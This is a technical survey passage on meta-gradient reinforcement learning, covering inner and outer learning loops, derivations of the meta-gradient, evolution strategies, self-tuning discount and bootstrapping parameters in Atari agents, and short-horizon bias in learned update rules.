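# Meta-gradient discovery of reinforcement learning update rules and learned inner objectives

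## Background on the two learning loops and the gradient that links them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward. An update rule turns the agent's experience into changes in its parameters. Researchers have traditionally written these rules by hand. In meta-reinforcement learning, a second learning process produces part or all of the rule. It runs the rule on one or more agents, measures how well they come to perform, and adjusts the rule. It often makes this adjustment using the meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the agents' later performance with respect to the numbers that define the rule.

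In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) explain that ordinary reinforcement learning learns a policy, while meta-reinforcement learning learns the algorithm that outputs the policy. They add that human work then shifts to building the training environments and choosing what form the learned part may take.

### Reinforcement learning in three rooms

In a simple example, a robot is in the first of three rooms. It can pick up a coin for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or walk to the second room for a reward of 0 and then on to the third, where it receives a reward of 3 and the episode ends. The robot's policy maps what it observes to probabilities over actions. In the first room, this robot's policy is to choose walking half the time.

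The return is the sum of rewards over time. Usually a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, walking gives a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the coin gives 1. With γ = 0.3, walking gives only 0.9, so the coin becomes the better choice even though the rooms have not changed.

A value function predicts the return from a state. For the half-and-half robot with γ = 0.9, the correct values are 3 in the second room and 1.85 in the first (half of 2.7 plus half of 1). The robot has to estimate these. It could wait for each episode to end and use the return it received. The alternative is bootstrapping, which moves a prediction towards a target that contains the agent's own later predictions. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard form, the temporal-difference update:

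V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current state, s′ the next one, r the reward and α the step size. Both predictions start at 0, and α = 0.5. The first walk leaves the first room's prediction at 0, because the second room's prediction is still 0, and then raises the second room's prediction to 1.5. The second walk raises the first room's prediction to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.675, because each update passes the effect of the reward back by one prediction.

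To improve the policy itself, a policy-gradient method changes the parameters θ in the direction

(G − V(s)) ∇θ log π(a|s)

where G is the return and π(a|s) is the probability of the action taken. If the robot's predictions are correct, walking yields 2.7 against an expected 1.85, so the update makes walking more likely. The coin falls short of expectation by the same 0.85, and the update makes it less likely.

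Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no teacher supplies the true value function, so nearly every algorithm trains on a proxy for it. The choice of proxy strongly influences what kind of algorithm results. People had to make that choice, including setting the discount factor γ and deciding when to bootstrap, and the paper proposes learning it instead.

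### The inner loop and the outer loop

The inner loop is the agent's ordinary learning, which changes its parameters θ. The slower outer loop changes the meta-parameters η, which shape the inner loop's updates. η can be a single discount factor or all the weights of a neural network that computes the agent's loss. A lifetime is one agent's training from fresh parameters to the end of its experience budget, and it can span many episodes. Some methods run both loops side by side during one lifetime. Others discover a rule over many lifetimes, then freeze it and use it to train new agents.

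The outer loop optimises a score called the outer objective. This is usually return, but the designer must choose which part of the agent's lifetime counts. Beck and colleagues describe two conventions. One gives the agent an unscored exploration period and counts only the later episodes, which leads to riskier exploration. The other counts every step, so risks that go wrong lower the rule's score.

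### Deriving the meta-gradient

Take a single inner update on a loss L that depends on η:

θ′ = θ − α ∇θL(θ; η)

Let J(θ′) be the outer loss, where lower is better. The meta-parameters do not appear in J directly. They matter only through θ′, so the chain rule gives

dJ/dη = (∂θ′/∂η)ᵀ ∇J(θ′) = −α (∂²L/∂θ∂η)ᵀ ∇J(θ′)

The factor ∇J(θ′) gives the direction in parameter space along which the outer loss rises fastest. The mixed second derivative measures how a small change in η affects the inner gradient. The outer loop uses their product to adjust η so that the inner update produces parameters with a lower outer loss.

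With a real agent, the return depends on θ′ through an environment that we can't differentiate through. The policy gradient avoids this problem. The updated agent collects fresh experience, and the estimator from the three-room example, with its sign reversed, replaces ∇J(θ′). Xu and colleagues score the updated agent on the next stretch of experience, using a fixed reference discount rather than the one being adjusted. If the outer loop could also change the discount used for scoring, it might improve a prediction score just by favoring returns that are easy to predict.

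One update is rarely the whole story, since the same η shapes every update that follows. Let the agent make K updates, θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α∇θL(θₖ; η), and differentiate both sides:

dθₖ₊₁/dη = (I − αHₖ) dθₖ/dη − αMₖ

Hₖ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to θ, and Mₖ is the matrix of mixed derivatives. The term −αMₖ is the direct effect of η on the current update. The other term carries forward the effect of η on all earlier updates, including how the resulting change in θₖ alters the current gradient. The recursion starts from zero because θ₀ does not depend on η. After K steps, the meta-gradient is (dθ_K/dη)ᵀ∇J(θ_K).

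### A worked example

Let θ and η be single numbers. The inner loss is (θ − η)²/2, so the inner loop moves θ towards η. The outer loss is (θ_K − 2)²/2, which is smallest when θ equals 2 after K updates. Set α = 0.1 and θ₀ = 0.

The inner gradient is θ − η, so each update gives θₖ₊₁ = 0.9θₖ + 0.1η, and after K updates

θ_K = η(1 − 0.9ᴷ)

The recursion agrees. Here H = 1 and M = −1, so dθₖ/dη runs 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, which is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. The meta-gradient is (θ_K − 2)(1 − 0.9ᴷ), and it vanishes at

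η = 2/(1 − 0.9ᴷ)

A person setting this target by hand would write 2. The outer loop arrives at 2 only in the limit of an endless lifetime.

| Lifetime K | Best inner target η | Outer loss after one update | Outer loss at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 162 |
| 5 | 4.88 | 1.14 | 4.16 |
| 20 | 2.28 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.62 | about 0 |

One update covers a tenth of the distance to the target, so for K = 1 the best rule sets the target at 20, ten times too far away, and the outer loss after that update is exactly zero. If the same rule trains a new agent for longer, θ reaches 3.8 after two updates and 5.42 after three, where the outer loss of 5.85 is already worse than the initial loss of 2. At convergence, θ is 20 and the outer loss is 162. The loss grows because the target was optimised for one-step lifetimes, not because an optimiser failed.

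Conversely, the table shows that targets selected for long lifetimes do worse after the first update. Learned rules for real agents show a similar tradeoff. The learned rule in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) accounts for the length of the agent's lifetime. Agents with a long training horizon typically had lower returns at each step than agents with a short one, but later surpassed the short-horizon agents' final return.

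### What it costs to differentiate through learning

A larger K adds negligible computation in the toy problem, but in a neural network it is the main computational burden. Automatic differentiation, the software technique for computing derivatives of programs, can handle the recursion in two ways. Forward mode updates the matrix dθₖ/dη as the agent trains. It needs no record of past updates, but the matrix has one column for every meta-parameter, so forward mode is practical for a handful of meta-parameters and prohibitive when η is itself a network. Reverse mode runs all K updates first, then works backwards from the outer loss, multiplying a single vector by each step's derivatives in turn. In *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) found reverse mode in every open-source repository for gradient-based meta-optimisation that they checked.

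Backpropagating through K updates takes a lot of memory. For each update, the computer needs the parameters as they stood at that moment, the optimiser's state (typically running averages of past gradients) and the activations, which are the intermediate results inside the network. Kemaev and colleagues give the peak memory of the straightforward method as O(K(|A| + |θ| + |v|)), where |θ|, |v| and |A| are the sizes of the parameters, optimiser state and activations. Gradient checkpointing lowers this to O(|A| + K(|θ| + |v|)) by discarding the activations and recomputing them for one update at a time, but memory and computation still grow in proportion to K. For an agent with a million four-byte parameters and an optimiser that keeps two running averages per parameter, the parameters and optimiser state take up 12 megabytes per update, 12 gigabytes for a thousand updates, and 1.2 terabytes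 for a hundred thousand.

Better engineering helps with part of this. Kemaev and colleagues combine the two modes to exploit the symmetry of the Hessian. Across language models of 57 to 306 million parameters, this cut the working memory for activations by about 75% in four configurations out of five, and by more than 90% in the best case. The memory for stored parameters still grows with K, though, and these tests used only 2, 4 or 8 inner updates.

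Most practitioners therefore truncate, differentiating through only the last few updates. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) derives the gradient through all the updates of a lifetime, but its implementation backpropagates through a smaller sliding window because of memory limits. Another reason to truncate is that repeated multiplication by (I − αHₖ) can make the gradient vanish or explode. In the worked example each factor is 0.9, so the first update's direct contribution to dθ_K/dη shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.014 by the twentieth update. Where the loss has negative curvature, the factors exceed 1 and the product can explode. Truncation limits memory use and keeps the product short, but it biases the search towards rules whose benefits appear quickly.

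### Evolution strategies

An outer loop can also do without the derivative. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with a method that needs only the final score of each trial, and others have since applied it to update rules. The outer loop draws random vectors ε₁ to εₙ from a normal distribution and perturbs the meta-parameters to η + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the perturbation. It trains an agent for a lifetime under each perturbed rule and records the score Fᵢ. Then it moves η towards the perturbations that scored well:

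η ← η + β · (1/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ

where β is the outer step size. The quadratic example shows why this works. Start at η = 0 with K = 1 and σ = 1, let F be minus the outer loss, and try the pair ε = +1 and ε = −1. The two agents end at 0.1 and −0.1, with scores of −1.805 and −2.205. The weighted average is (−1.805 + 2.205)/2 = 0.2. The exact meta-gradient of the outer loss at that point is −0.2, so both methods give the same instruction: raise η.

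With evolution strategies, memory no longer depends on K, because the method doesn't need to revisit the agent's history. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses evolution strategies for this reason and because random perturbation smooths a rugged outer loss. *Behaviour Distillation* (2024) also recommends them when a meta-gradient would have to pass through hundreds or thousands of updates.

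Each outer step of evolution strategies requires n lifetimes of training. Salimans and colleagues show that the estimator amounts to a finite difference in random directions, which suggests that it scales poorly as the number of parameters grows, although they argue that the intrinsic difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of parameters. When they used the method to train policies directly, they needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a standard policy-gradient method to match it on most Atari games. Evolution may still be the better choice for discovering update rules. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that it often finds better algorithms than meta-gradients do.

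Evolution strategies make long lifetimes practical, which removes the need to truncate. But the answer still depends on the length of the lifetime. With K = 1, evolution strategies would also produce a target of 20.

### Three meanings of "objective"

The worked example has two objectives. The outer objective is for θ to equal 2 at the end of the lifetime. The inner objective, which the rule gives the agent, is for θ to approach η. Setting η to 20 can bring θ to 2 by the end of the lifetime, so one cannot infer either objective from the other without knowing the lifetime.

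The same gap can appear in the three-room example. Suppose the outer loop scores robots on undiscounted reward and settles on γ = 0.5 for the inner loop. This is plausible because, as Xu and colleagues note, many algorithms converge faster with lower discounts. Walking is then worth 1.5 against the coin's 1, so walking scores higher under both objectives. If the rule is then used to train a new robot in a row of five rooms, with the reward of 3 at the far end, the discounted return from walking falls to 3 × 0.5³ = 0.375, and the robot learns to take the coin. Walking would still score higher under the outer objective if it were applied there.

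The outer objective may itself be a proxy for return. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) applies the one-update meta-gradient to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, tuning a coefficient that sets how closely the agent must imitate the recorded behaviour. These agents cannot collect new returns, so the outer loss for the acting policy uses the agent's own value predictions to estimate whether an update improved its actions, and subtracts a penalty for uncertain gains. The method's average score across fifteen benchmark tasks was 83.0. Replacing only that outer loss with either of two simpler ones lowered the average to 78.8 or 79.4.

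"Objective" can also mean whatever the trained agent comes to pursue. If the third room always had a green door during training, a robot that learned to walk there may have learned to seek the reward or to head for green doors. Neither the outer score nor the formula for the inner loss would distinguish the two. Telling them apart requires observing the agent in new conditions or examining its parameters. Mesa-optimization, the idea that a trained model might itself run a search in pursuit of some goal, concerns objectives in this sense. The quadratic example has no objective of this kind, because it trains a single number rather than an agent that acts.

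### Learned rules and recurrent agents

In another family of meta-reinforcement learning methods, the learned algorithm does not change the agent's weights. One example is RL², which Beck and colleagues treat as one of the field's two canonical algorithms. Its agent is a recurrent neural network that receives its past actions and rewards as inputs and carries an internal state from step to step and across episodes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the network's weights over many tasks. The agent can then adapt to a new task with its weights frozen, because the inner loop runs in its activations. According to *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), an inner algorithm of this kind can have very different properties from the outer algorithm that produced it.

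A learned update rule changes an agent's weights but exists separately from any agent it trains. Researchers can freeze η, print it if it is small enough, and apply it to a network that has never seen the training tasks. In a recurrent agent, the learning algorithm and the policy share one set of weights, which *Meta-Policy Gradients* (2020) considers an obstacle to both interpretation and generalisation. Beck and colleagues write that the recurrent method RL² directly approximates the best possible behaviour for its training tasks, but that generalising beyond them is hard. They add that an inner loop built on policy gradients adapts more slowly but can, under certain conditions, learn any given task.

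### Early history

In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. He relied on evolution instead of gradients, and conceded that the computers of the day were too weak for the self-reference he described. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) dates the first proposals to train such systems by backpropagation to 1991. In 1992 Richard Sutton published Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD), which gives each input of a linear learner its own learning rate and adjusts those rates by gradient descent as data arrive. Sutton also interpreted IDBD as a running form of cross-validation, the principle on which Xu and colleagues later based their method. Learning rates, or step sizes, long remained a common target for this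 kind of tuning, and they are the main subject of *A History of Meta-gradient* (2022). Sources differ on when metalearning was first used in reinforcement learning. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* gives 1995, while Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, counts a reward-maximising mechanism in the 1987 thesis and self-modifying policies from 1994. Schmidhuber also reserves the term "true metalearning" for systems that can rewrite their own learning algorithm in a general programming language, which excludes both IDBD and an outer loop that tunes a discount factor.

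## Learning the discount and the bootstrapping parameter during training

Sutton's IDBD adjusted how far each update moves a prediction, and Xu and colleagues used the same principle to adjust the target that the prediction moves towards. Their agent tunes the discount factor γ and a bootstrapping parameter λ while it learns a single Atari game. Because the tuning and the learning happen together in one agent's lifetime, the method produces a trained agent and a history of γ and λ values, but not a fixed rule for training other agents.

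### The λ-return

The λ-return covers one-step bootstrapping, waiting for the episode to end, and everything between the two:

gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + γλgₜ₊₁

At each step, the estimate of future reward is a weighted average of the agent's own prediction for the next state, with weight 1 − λ, and what actually followed, with weight λ. Suppose the robot in the three rooms has walked once and now predicts 1.5 for the second room, where the correct value is 3. With γ = 0.9, the first room's target on the next walk is 1.35 if λ = 0, 2.025 if λ = 0.5 and 2.7 if λ = 1.

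If the second room's prediction were already correct, the target would be 2.7 for every λ. For an agent that stores a separate prediction for each state, λ therefore affects how quickly and how noisily the predictions converge, but not the values they converge to. With a neural network, which can't represent every value function exactly, λ can change those values too. Changing γ changes what the value function predicts. At γ = 0.3, a walk is worth 0.9 instead of 2.7, whatever λ is.

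But γ also has some of the same effects as λ. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the discount's role in defining the agent's objective from its role in damping the effect of later predictions on earlier ones. A low γ can therefore help an agent whose later predictions are unreliable, even if the designer doesn't care when rewards arrive.

### One step of the algorithm

The agent first updates θ on a stretch of experience, using the current γ and λ. The update is a standard actor-critic one, which trains a policy and a value function together and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy random. The updated agent then gets a score on a different stretch of experience, computed with a fixed outer discount γ̄. Finally, the chain rule gives the derivative of that score with respect to γ and λ. These two numbers enter the update only through the return g, so the derivative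 of the new parameters is simple:

∂θ′/∂γ = α (∂g/∂γ) [∇θ log π(a|s) + b∇θV(s)]

where b is the weight on the value loss. The formula for λ has the same form.

The three-room example shows which way γ moves. Suppose the robot's policy has one parameter, the log-odds of walking, and the update has no value term. The robot walks half the time, so ∇θ log π is 0.5 for a walk. With λ = 1, a walk returns 3γ, whose derivative is 3, so ∂θ′/∂γ = 1.5α. With an outer discount of 0.9, the average policy gradient on fresh experience is 0.425 in favour of walking. Its product with ∂θ′/∂γ is positive, so the outer loop raises γ. With an outer discount of 0.3, a walk is worth 0.9 and the coin is worth 1, so the policy gradient is −0.025 and the outer loop lowers γ.

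In this calculation, γ keeps rising towards 1 instead of stopping at the outer value of 0.9, because a higher γ makes the next update push harder towards walking. As with the inner target of 20 in the quadratic example, the outer loop favours whatever makes the next update most effective.

Xu and colleagues count only the effect of γ and λ on the latest update and drop the term that carries earlier effects forward, which is the most severe form of truncation. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that most work on tuning within one lifetime does the same. The method needs no extra experience, because two stretches of experience can swap roles, each serving once for training and once for scoring. Its computational overhead is also modest. On the same hardware, the agent processed about 13,000 environment steps per second, compared with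 20,000 without the outer loop.

### Why a person has to fix the outer discount

The half-and-half robot has an expected return of 0.95 with a discount of 0.3, 1.85 with 0.9 and 2 with no discounting. An outer loop that could change γ̄ could therefore improve the score by raising γ̄, without changing the robot's behaviour. If the score measured prediction quality, the outer loop could usually improve it by lowering γ̄ instead.

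Wang and colleagues measured this second shortcut, using a method that does not differentiate through the agent's updates. They added a small network that outputs a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state, and trained it to reduce the squared temporal-difference error. The discount multiplies part of the target in that error, so lowering it makes the target depend less on later predictions. On a simulated navigation task, the discounts collapsed to about 0.911 in every state. Without the penalties meant to keep the discounts away from the limits and near a preset value, they fell to exactly 0.9, the lower limit.

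Held-out data didn't prevent the collapse. When the value function trained on half of each batch and the discount network on the other half, the average discount still ended at 0.9000 in all three environments. That agent scored 616 on a simulated humanoid, against 5,371 for the same algorithm with a fixed discount of 0.99. Comparing the one-step target with a five-step return computed using a separate reference discount did prevent the collapse. The humanoid score rose to 6,908, and on the navigation task the discounts averaged 0.971 and varied between states. Xu and colleagues use both held-out experience and a fixed reference, and these results suggest that held-out experience alone would not have been enough.

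"Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning" chose the outer discount by hand. With fixed discounts, the baseline agent's median Atari score was 144.4% at 0.99, 211.9% at 0.995, 208.5% at 0.998 and 114.9% at 0.999. The paper then tested the meta-gradient agent with outer discounts of 0.99 and 0.995. A designer still has to pick a discount, but it is now used to evaluate the agent's updates rather than to compute them.

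### A value function for a moving target

When γ changes, the value function's predictions become inaccurate. If γ rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the correct value of the first room for the half-and-half robot increases from 0.95 to 1.85, and every prediction learned under the old discount is too low. Xu and colleagues address this by giving γ and λ to the policy and value networks as extra inputs. The networks then learn predictions for a range of discounts and can switch between them instead of relearning after every change.

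In tests, an agent that learned γ without receiving it as an input had a median score of 183%, below the 211.9% of the baseline with no outer loop. With γ as an input, the agent's median score was 267.9%.

### The Atari experiment

The experiment trained agents on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames per game. The baseline was IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that collects experience on many machines at once. Scores are medians over the games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. Evaluation episodes began either from positions taken from human play or, as in training, after a random number of idle actions. The discount in each column is the one used in training if γ was fixed, and the outer discount if γ was learned.

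| Learned during training | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | Idle starts, 0.99 | Idle starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (IMPALA) | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Most of the benefit came from learning γ. Learning λ alone helped a little from human starts and hurt from idle starts, and learning it together with γ helped further only with the better outer discount, 0.995. Even with the worse outer discount, 0.99, an agent that learned γ beat IMPALA with its hand-tuned 0.995, scoring 233.2% to 211.9% from human starts and 280.9% to 257.1% from idle starts.

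The reason for the gain is less clear. The baseline used one discount for all 57 games, while the outer loop could find a different one for each game and change it during training. Xu and colleagues report only medians for their search over fixed discounts, so we can't tell how much of the gain a separate fixed discount for each game would have produced.

"Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning" plots γ and λ over time for every game but doesn't summarise the values in numbers. A toy problem in the paper is easier to interpret. It uses a ten-step chain in which the reward alternates between +0.1 and zero-mean noise, and each state has its own γ. The outer objective was to predict the undiscounted return. The outer loop learned a high γ in the states with the small reward and a low γ in the noisy ones. Cutting the return short in the noisy states keeps out noise but also ignores small rewards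 further along the chain.

### STAC and STACX

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to all the differentiable settings in IMPALA's loss. Its agent, STAC, tunes γ, λ, and the weights on the policy loss, the value loss and the entropy bonus. The outer loss is IMPALA's usual loss with fixed settings, plus a penalty for changing the policy too much in one update. The inner loss starts nearly identical to the outer loss and can become less similar as STAC tunes its settings.

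STAC also tunes a sixth number, which belongs to a correction for stale data. IMPALA's machines play with slightly old copies of the policy, so the learner weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the current policy π to its probability under the old policy μ. Large ratios make learning unstable, and IMPALA's standard correction, V-trace, caps them, here at 1. The cap is hard to tune by gradient, so Zahavy and colleagues introduced "leaky V-trace", which lets part of the uncapped ratio through:

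ρ = w · min(1, π/μ) + (1 − w) · π/μ

For an action that is now three times as likely as before, the ratio is 3 and the capped ratio is 1, so w = 0.9 gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A lower w passes information back through the predictions faster but with more variance. It also changes which policy the value function evaluates. Under the full cap (w = 1), that policy is between the old one and the current one, and lowering w moves it towards the current one.

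The correction uses the weight w in two places, and the proof that leaky V-trace converges requires a specific one of the two values to be at least as large as the other. Zahavy and colleagues let the outer loop tune the two separately without imposing this condition, and the learned values satisfied it 91.2% of the time.

STACX, the larger agent, has three heads on a shared network, each with its own policy, value function and set of six tuned numbers. Only the first head acts, and the outer loss scores only that head. The other two are auxiliary tasks, which help only to the extent that training them improves the shared network.

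On the 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames and three runs per game, the median score rose from 243% for IMPALA to 364% for STACX. Self-tuning accounts for only part of this gain, since adding the auxiliary heads with fixed settings also improved IMPALA. The ablations support tuning many hyperparameters together. Scores rose as more were tuned, whereas tuning γ alone gave 240%, slightly worse than no tuning. MuZero, which plans with a learned model and reuses old experience, had already reached 731% with the same number of frames.

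Zahavy and colleagues also retested the extra inputs for γ and λ. In their code, an agent tuning only γ and λ reached 240% without the inputs and 280.6% with them, so leaving them out did far less damage than in the 2018 experiment. But STACX did worse with such inputs, at about 307%, so their benefit seems to depend on the rest of the agent, and they can't be a general requirement.

Self-tuning also helped on simulated robot tasks, which were scored from 0 to 1,000. Over 30 million steps, it raised the mean score from 217 to 389 when the agent received measurements such as joint positions, and from 108 to 202 when the agent received images. On a harder set of tasks with delays, noise and broken sensors, the mean rose from 195 to 295. The auxiliary heads helped with images but not with measurements, where STACX reduced their loss weights but still scored lower than STAC. The learning rate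 and the outer discount were retuned by hand for these tasks, and none of the agents solved the hardest ones, such as the humanoid.

### What the learned numbers mean

Anyone can read the inner objective of these agents at any point in training, because it is a familiar loss whose settings are known and have textbook meanings. In that respect, it is the easiest kind of learned objective to interpret.

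The learned discount can still mislead observers about the outer objective. In the noisy chain, a γ near zero serves to reduce noise, and the outer objective doesn't discount the future at all. An observer who saw that γ might wrongly conclude that the agent is meant to ignore the future. Even when the two discounts match, the rest of the inner objective may differ from the outer one. In STACX, the acting head's discount typically settled at the outer value of 0.995, while the auxiliary heads moved to lower discounts and w fell late in training. Zahavy and colleagues caution that such changes show that the agent adapts, but not by themselves that the adaptation helps.

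The outer discount is a better guide to what the process optimises, but it is also a proxy. The Atari results are undiscounted game scores, whereas an outer discount of 0.995 reduces a reward 200 steps away to 37% of its value. Discounting less doesn't necessarily improve the score, since 0.999, the highest value in the search over fixed discounts, did worst.

### Offline reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

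Researchers now use the same method for agents that learn from recorded experience, where the best imitation coefficient varies between datasets. In *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) learn this coefficient during training by differentiating through the agent's updates. Using one configuration for 39 datasets, they improved on their baseline by 35% on average.

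Cho and colleagues argue that one coefficient has to serve two purposes, because the same policy both acts and supplies the actions used in bootstrapped targets. They train a separate policy for each purpose, each with its own coefficient, which starts at 5. The bootstrapping policy also has its own outer loss, which penalises updates that shift the targets. On three of the four datasets they plot, the acting policy ended up with more freedom to depart from the recorded behaviour than the bootstrapping policy. Fixing the bootstrapping coefficient at 5 lowered the average score over fifteen tasks from 83.0 to 75.9.

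They also trained new agents with both coefficients fixed from the start at the final learned values. These agents averaged 78.4, which suggests that how the coefficients change during training matters as well as their final values. However, most of the difference on the locomotion tasks came from a single dataset.

The outer loop has its own settings, which strongly affect the results here. Cho and colleagues chose the learning rate for the coefficients separately for each task, from three candidates, based on the resulting scores. On one dataset, raising it from 0.0003 to 0.002 cut the score from 111.0 to 45.4. With 0.0003 for every task, the average over the fifteen tasks works out to 78.1, barely above the 77.6 they measured for Tan and colleagues' method.

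## Bootstrapped meta-gradients and the short-sightedness they were built to fix

The self-tuning Atari agents adjusted their settings based on the effect of one update, although their designers cared about the game score after 200 million frames. Truncation creates a similar gap in most meta-gradient methods. The designer states one outer objective, such as return over all of training, but the outer loop follows the gradient of another that covers only a few updates. Bootstrapped meta-gradients, which a group at DeepMind proposed in 2021, account for later updates without differentiating through them. They reduce one error in the usual meta-gradient but leave several others.

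### Short-horizon bias in learned step sizes

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, measured how a short window affects a learned step size. They worked with supervised learning, where the data do not depend on the learner, so the bias isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

They began with a quadratic loss and noisy gradients. In a direction with curvature h, let A be the expected squared distance from the minimum and σ² the variance of the noise. An update with step size α changes A to

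(1 − αh)²A + α²h²σ²

The first term shrinks as the learner approaches the minimum, and the second is noise that the update adds. Suppose the loss has a steep direction with h = 1, A = 1 and σ² = 1, and a shallow one with h = 0.01, A = 100 and no noise. Each direction contributes ½hA = 0.5 to the loss. A step size of 1 leaves the steep part at 0.5 and cuts the shallow part to 0.49. A step size of 0.5 gives a lower total because it cuts the steep part to 0.25, although it cuts the shallow part only to 0.495.

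An outer loop that looks one update ahead therefore starts with a step size near 0.5 and keeps reducing it, reaching about 0.02 after a few hundred updates. At 0.02 the noise does almost no harm, but halving the distance in the shallow direction takes about 3,500 updates, compared with 69 at a step size of 1. It would be better to keep the step size large until the shallow direction is nearly finished, then lower it to remove the noise. But the benefit of the large steps appears only after that drop, which is outside the one-update window.

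Wu and colleagues ran the full version with 1,000 directions and 250 updates. A schedule optimised for the final loss reached a loss of 4.25. The one-step-ahead schedule reached 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached by the best constant settings. The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, or with the same curvature and noise in every direction, looking one step ahead was optimal.

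The effect was larger in a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues tuned step-size schedules for horizons between 100 and 20,000 updates, then trained the network for 20,000 updates with each schedule. With the schedule tuned for 100 updates, the network's final training loss was more than a thousand times its loss with the schedule tuned for the full run.

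These outer optimisers had already optimised their objective well, so a better one would not have helped. In early trials, Wu and colleagues even saw settings get stuck at values that happened to work, so more thorough optimisation would have made training worse.

### Updates that change the data

In reinforcement learning, the update rule also affects which experience the agent collects. If early updates push the robot in the three rooms towards the coin, it rarely reaches the third room, so the data for later updates contains few examples of the reward of 3. The usual meta-gradient leaves out this effect because it is computed with each batch of experience held fixed.

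Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, analysed the missing term, known as the sampling correction. If the agent makes two updates, the gradient of its expected final return is the average of

R(τ) · [(dθ₂/dη)ᵀ ∇log p(τ; θ₂) + (dθ₁/dη)ᵀ ∇log p(D₁; θ₁)]

Here τ is an episode after both updates, R(τ) is its return, and D₁ is the batch the agent collected between the updates. The first term is the usual meta-gradient. The second accounts for how η changed the contents of D₁. Most meta-gradient algorithms, including bootstrapped meta-gradients, leave out the second term.

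One reason to leave out the correction is that it adds noise. It multiplies the return by a sum over every episode in the inner batch, so its variance grows with batch size, whereas larger batches normally reduce variance. Vuorio and colleagues tested the correction on bandits, problems with a choice of actions but no changing state, where the outer loop tuned one learning rate for the early part of training and one for the late part. With the correction, the outer loop settled at the same optimum as it did with a brute-force estimate of the gradient, but without it, the outer loop drifted away from a local optimum. However, the corrected gradient through all 79 updates had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than the uncorrected gradient through one update.

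A longer window generally reduced the bias in these tests, but not at every length. *One Step at a Time* (2021) reports a more regular trade-off on a small problem, where each extra update in the window lowered the bias and raised the variance. But the reference for measuring bias was a 40-update meta-gradient, which is itself an approximation.

Vuorio and colleagues also tuned an exploration bonus in a grid world whose rewards swapped every 6,400 steps. The quality of the result depended largely on the length of the window. The correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones. Evolution strategies, which need no such correction, learned quickly and then lost their gains. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that none of the estimators was good enough to train complex update rules, although they had tested them only on small problems.

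### A disagreement about the Hessian

Differentiating through more than one update requires the Hessian of the agent's loss. In reinforcement learning, that loss is an average over experience that depends on θ. Several estimators, the best known being DiCE, add a term for this dependence. Vuorio and colleagues proved that the term introduces bias. The agent updates on the particular batch it collected, so the correct Hessian is that of the loss on that batch, which ordinary automatic differentiation computes.

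*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* recommends correcting the Hessian. The paper defines the true meta-gradient for an agent that makes the average update over all the batches it might have drawn. By that definition, ordinary automatic differentiation is biased whenever K is more than 1. With K = 1 the Hessian drops out, so agents that tune γ and λ one update at a time avoid this bias.

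The two definitions agree in the limit of very large batches. For ordinary batches, the definition of Vuorio and colleagues is closer to what agents do. Even so, adding a low-variance form of the correction substantially improved the scores of an Atari agent that tuned γ and λ through three updates. This gain is limited evidence for long windows, because the same agent with no outer loop could beat the uncorrected three-update version.

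The same paper proves a bound on another error in the gradient, caused by noise in each inner update. Even if the updates are right on average, their errors don't cancel because the outer loss is not linear in θ. For smooth losses, the bound grows exponentially with K and falls with the square root of the number of episodes per update. A longer window can therefore reduce short-sightedness but increase this error.

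### The wrong value function in the outer loss

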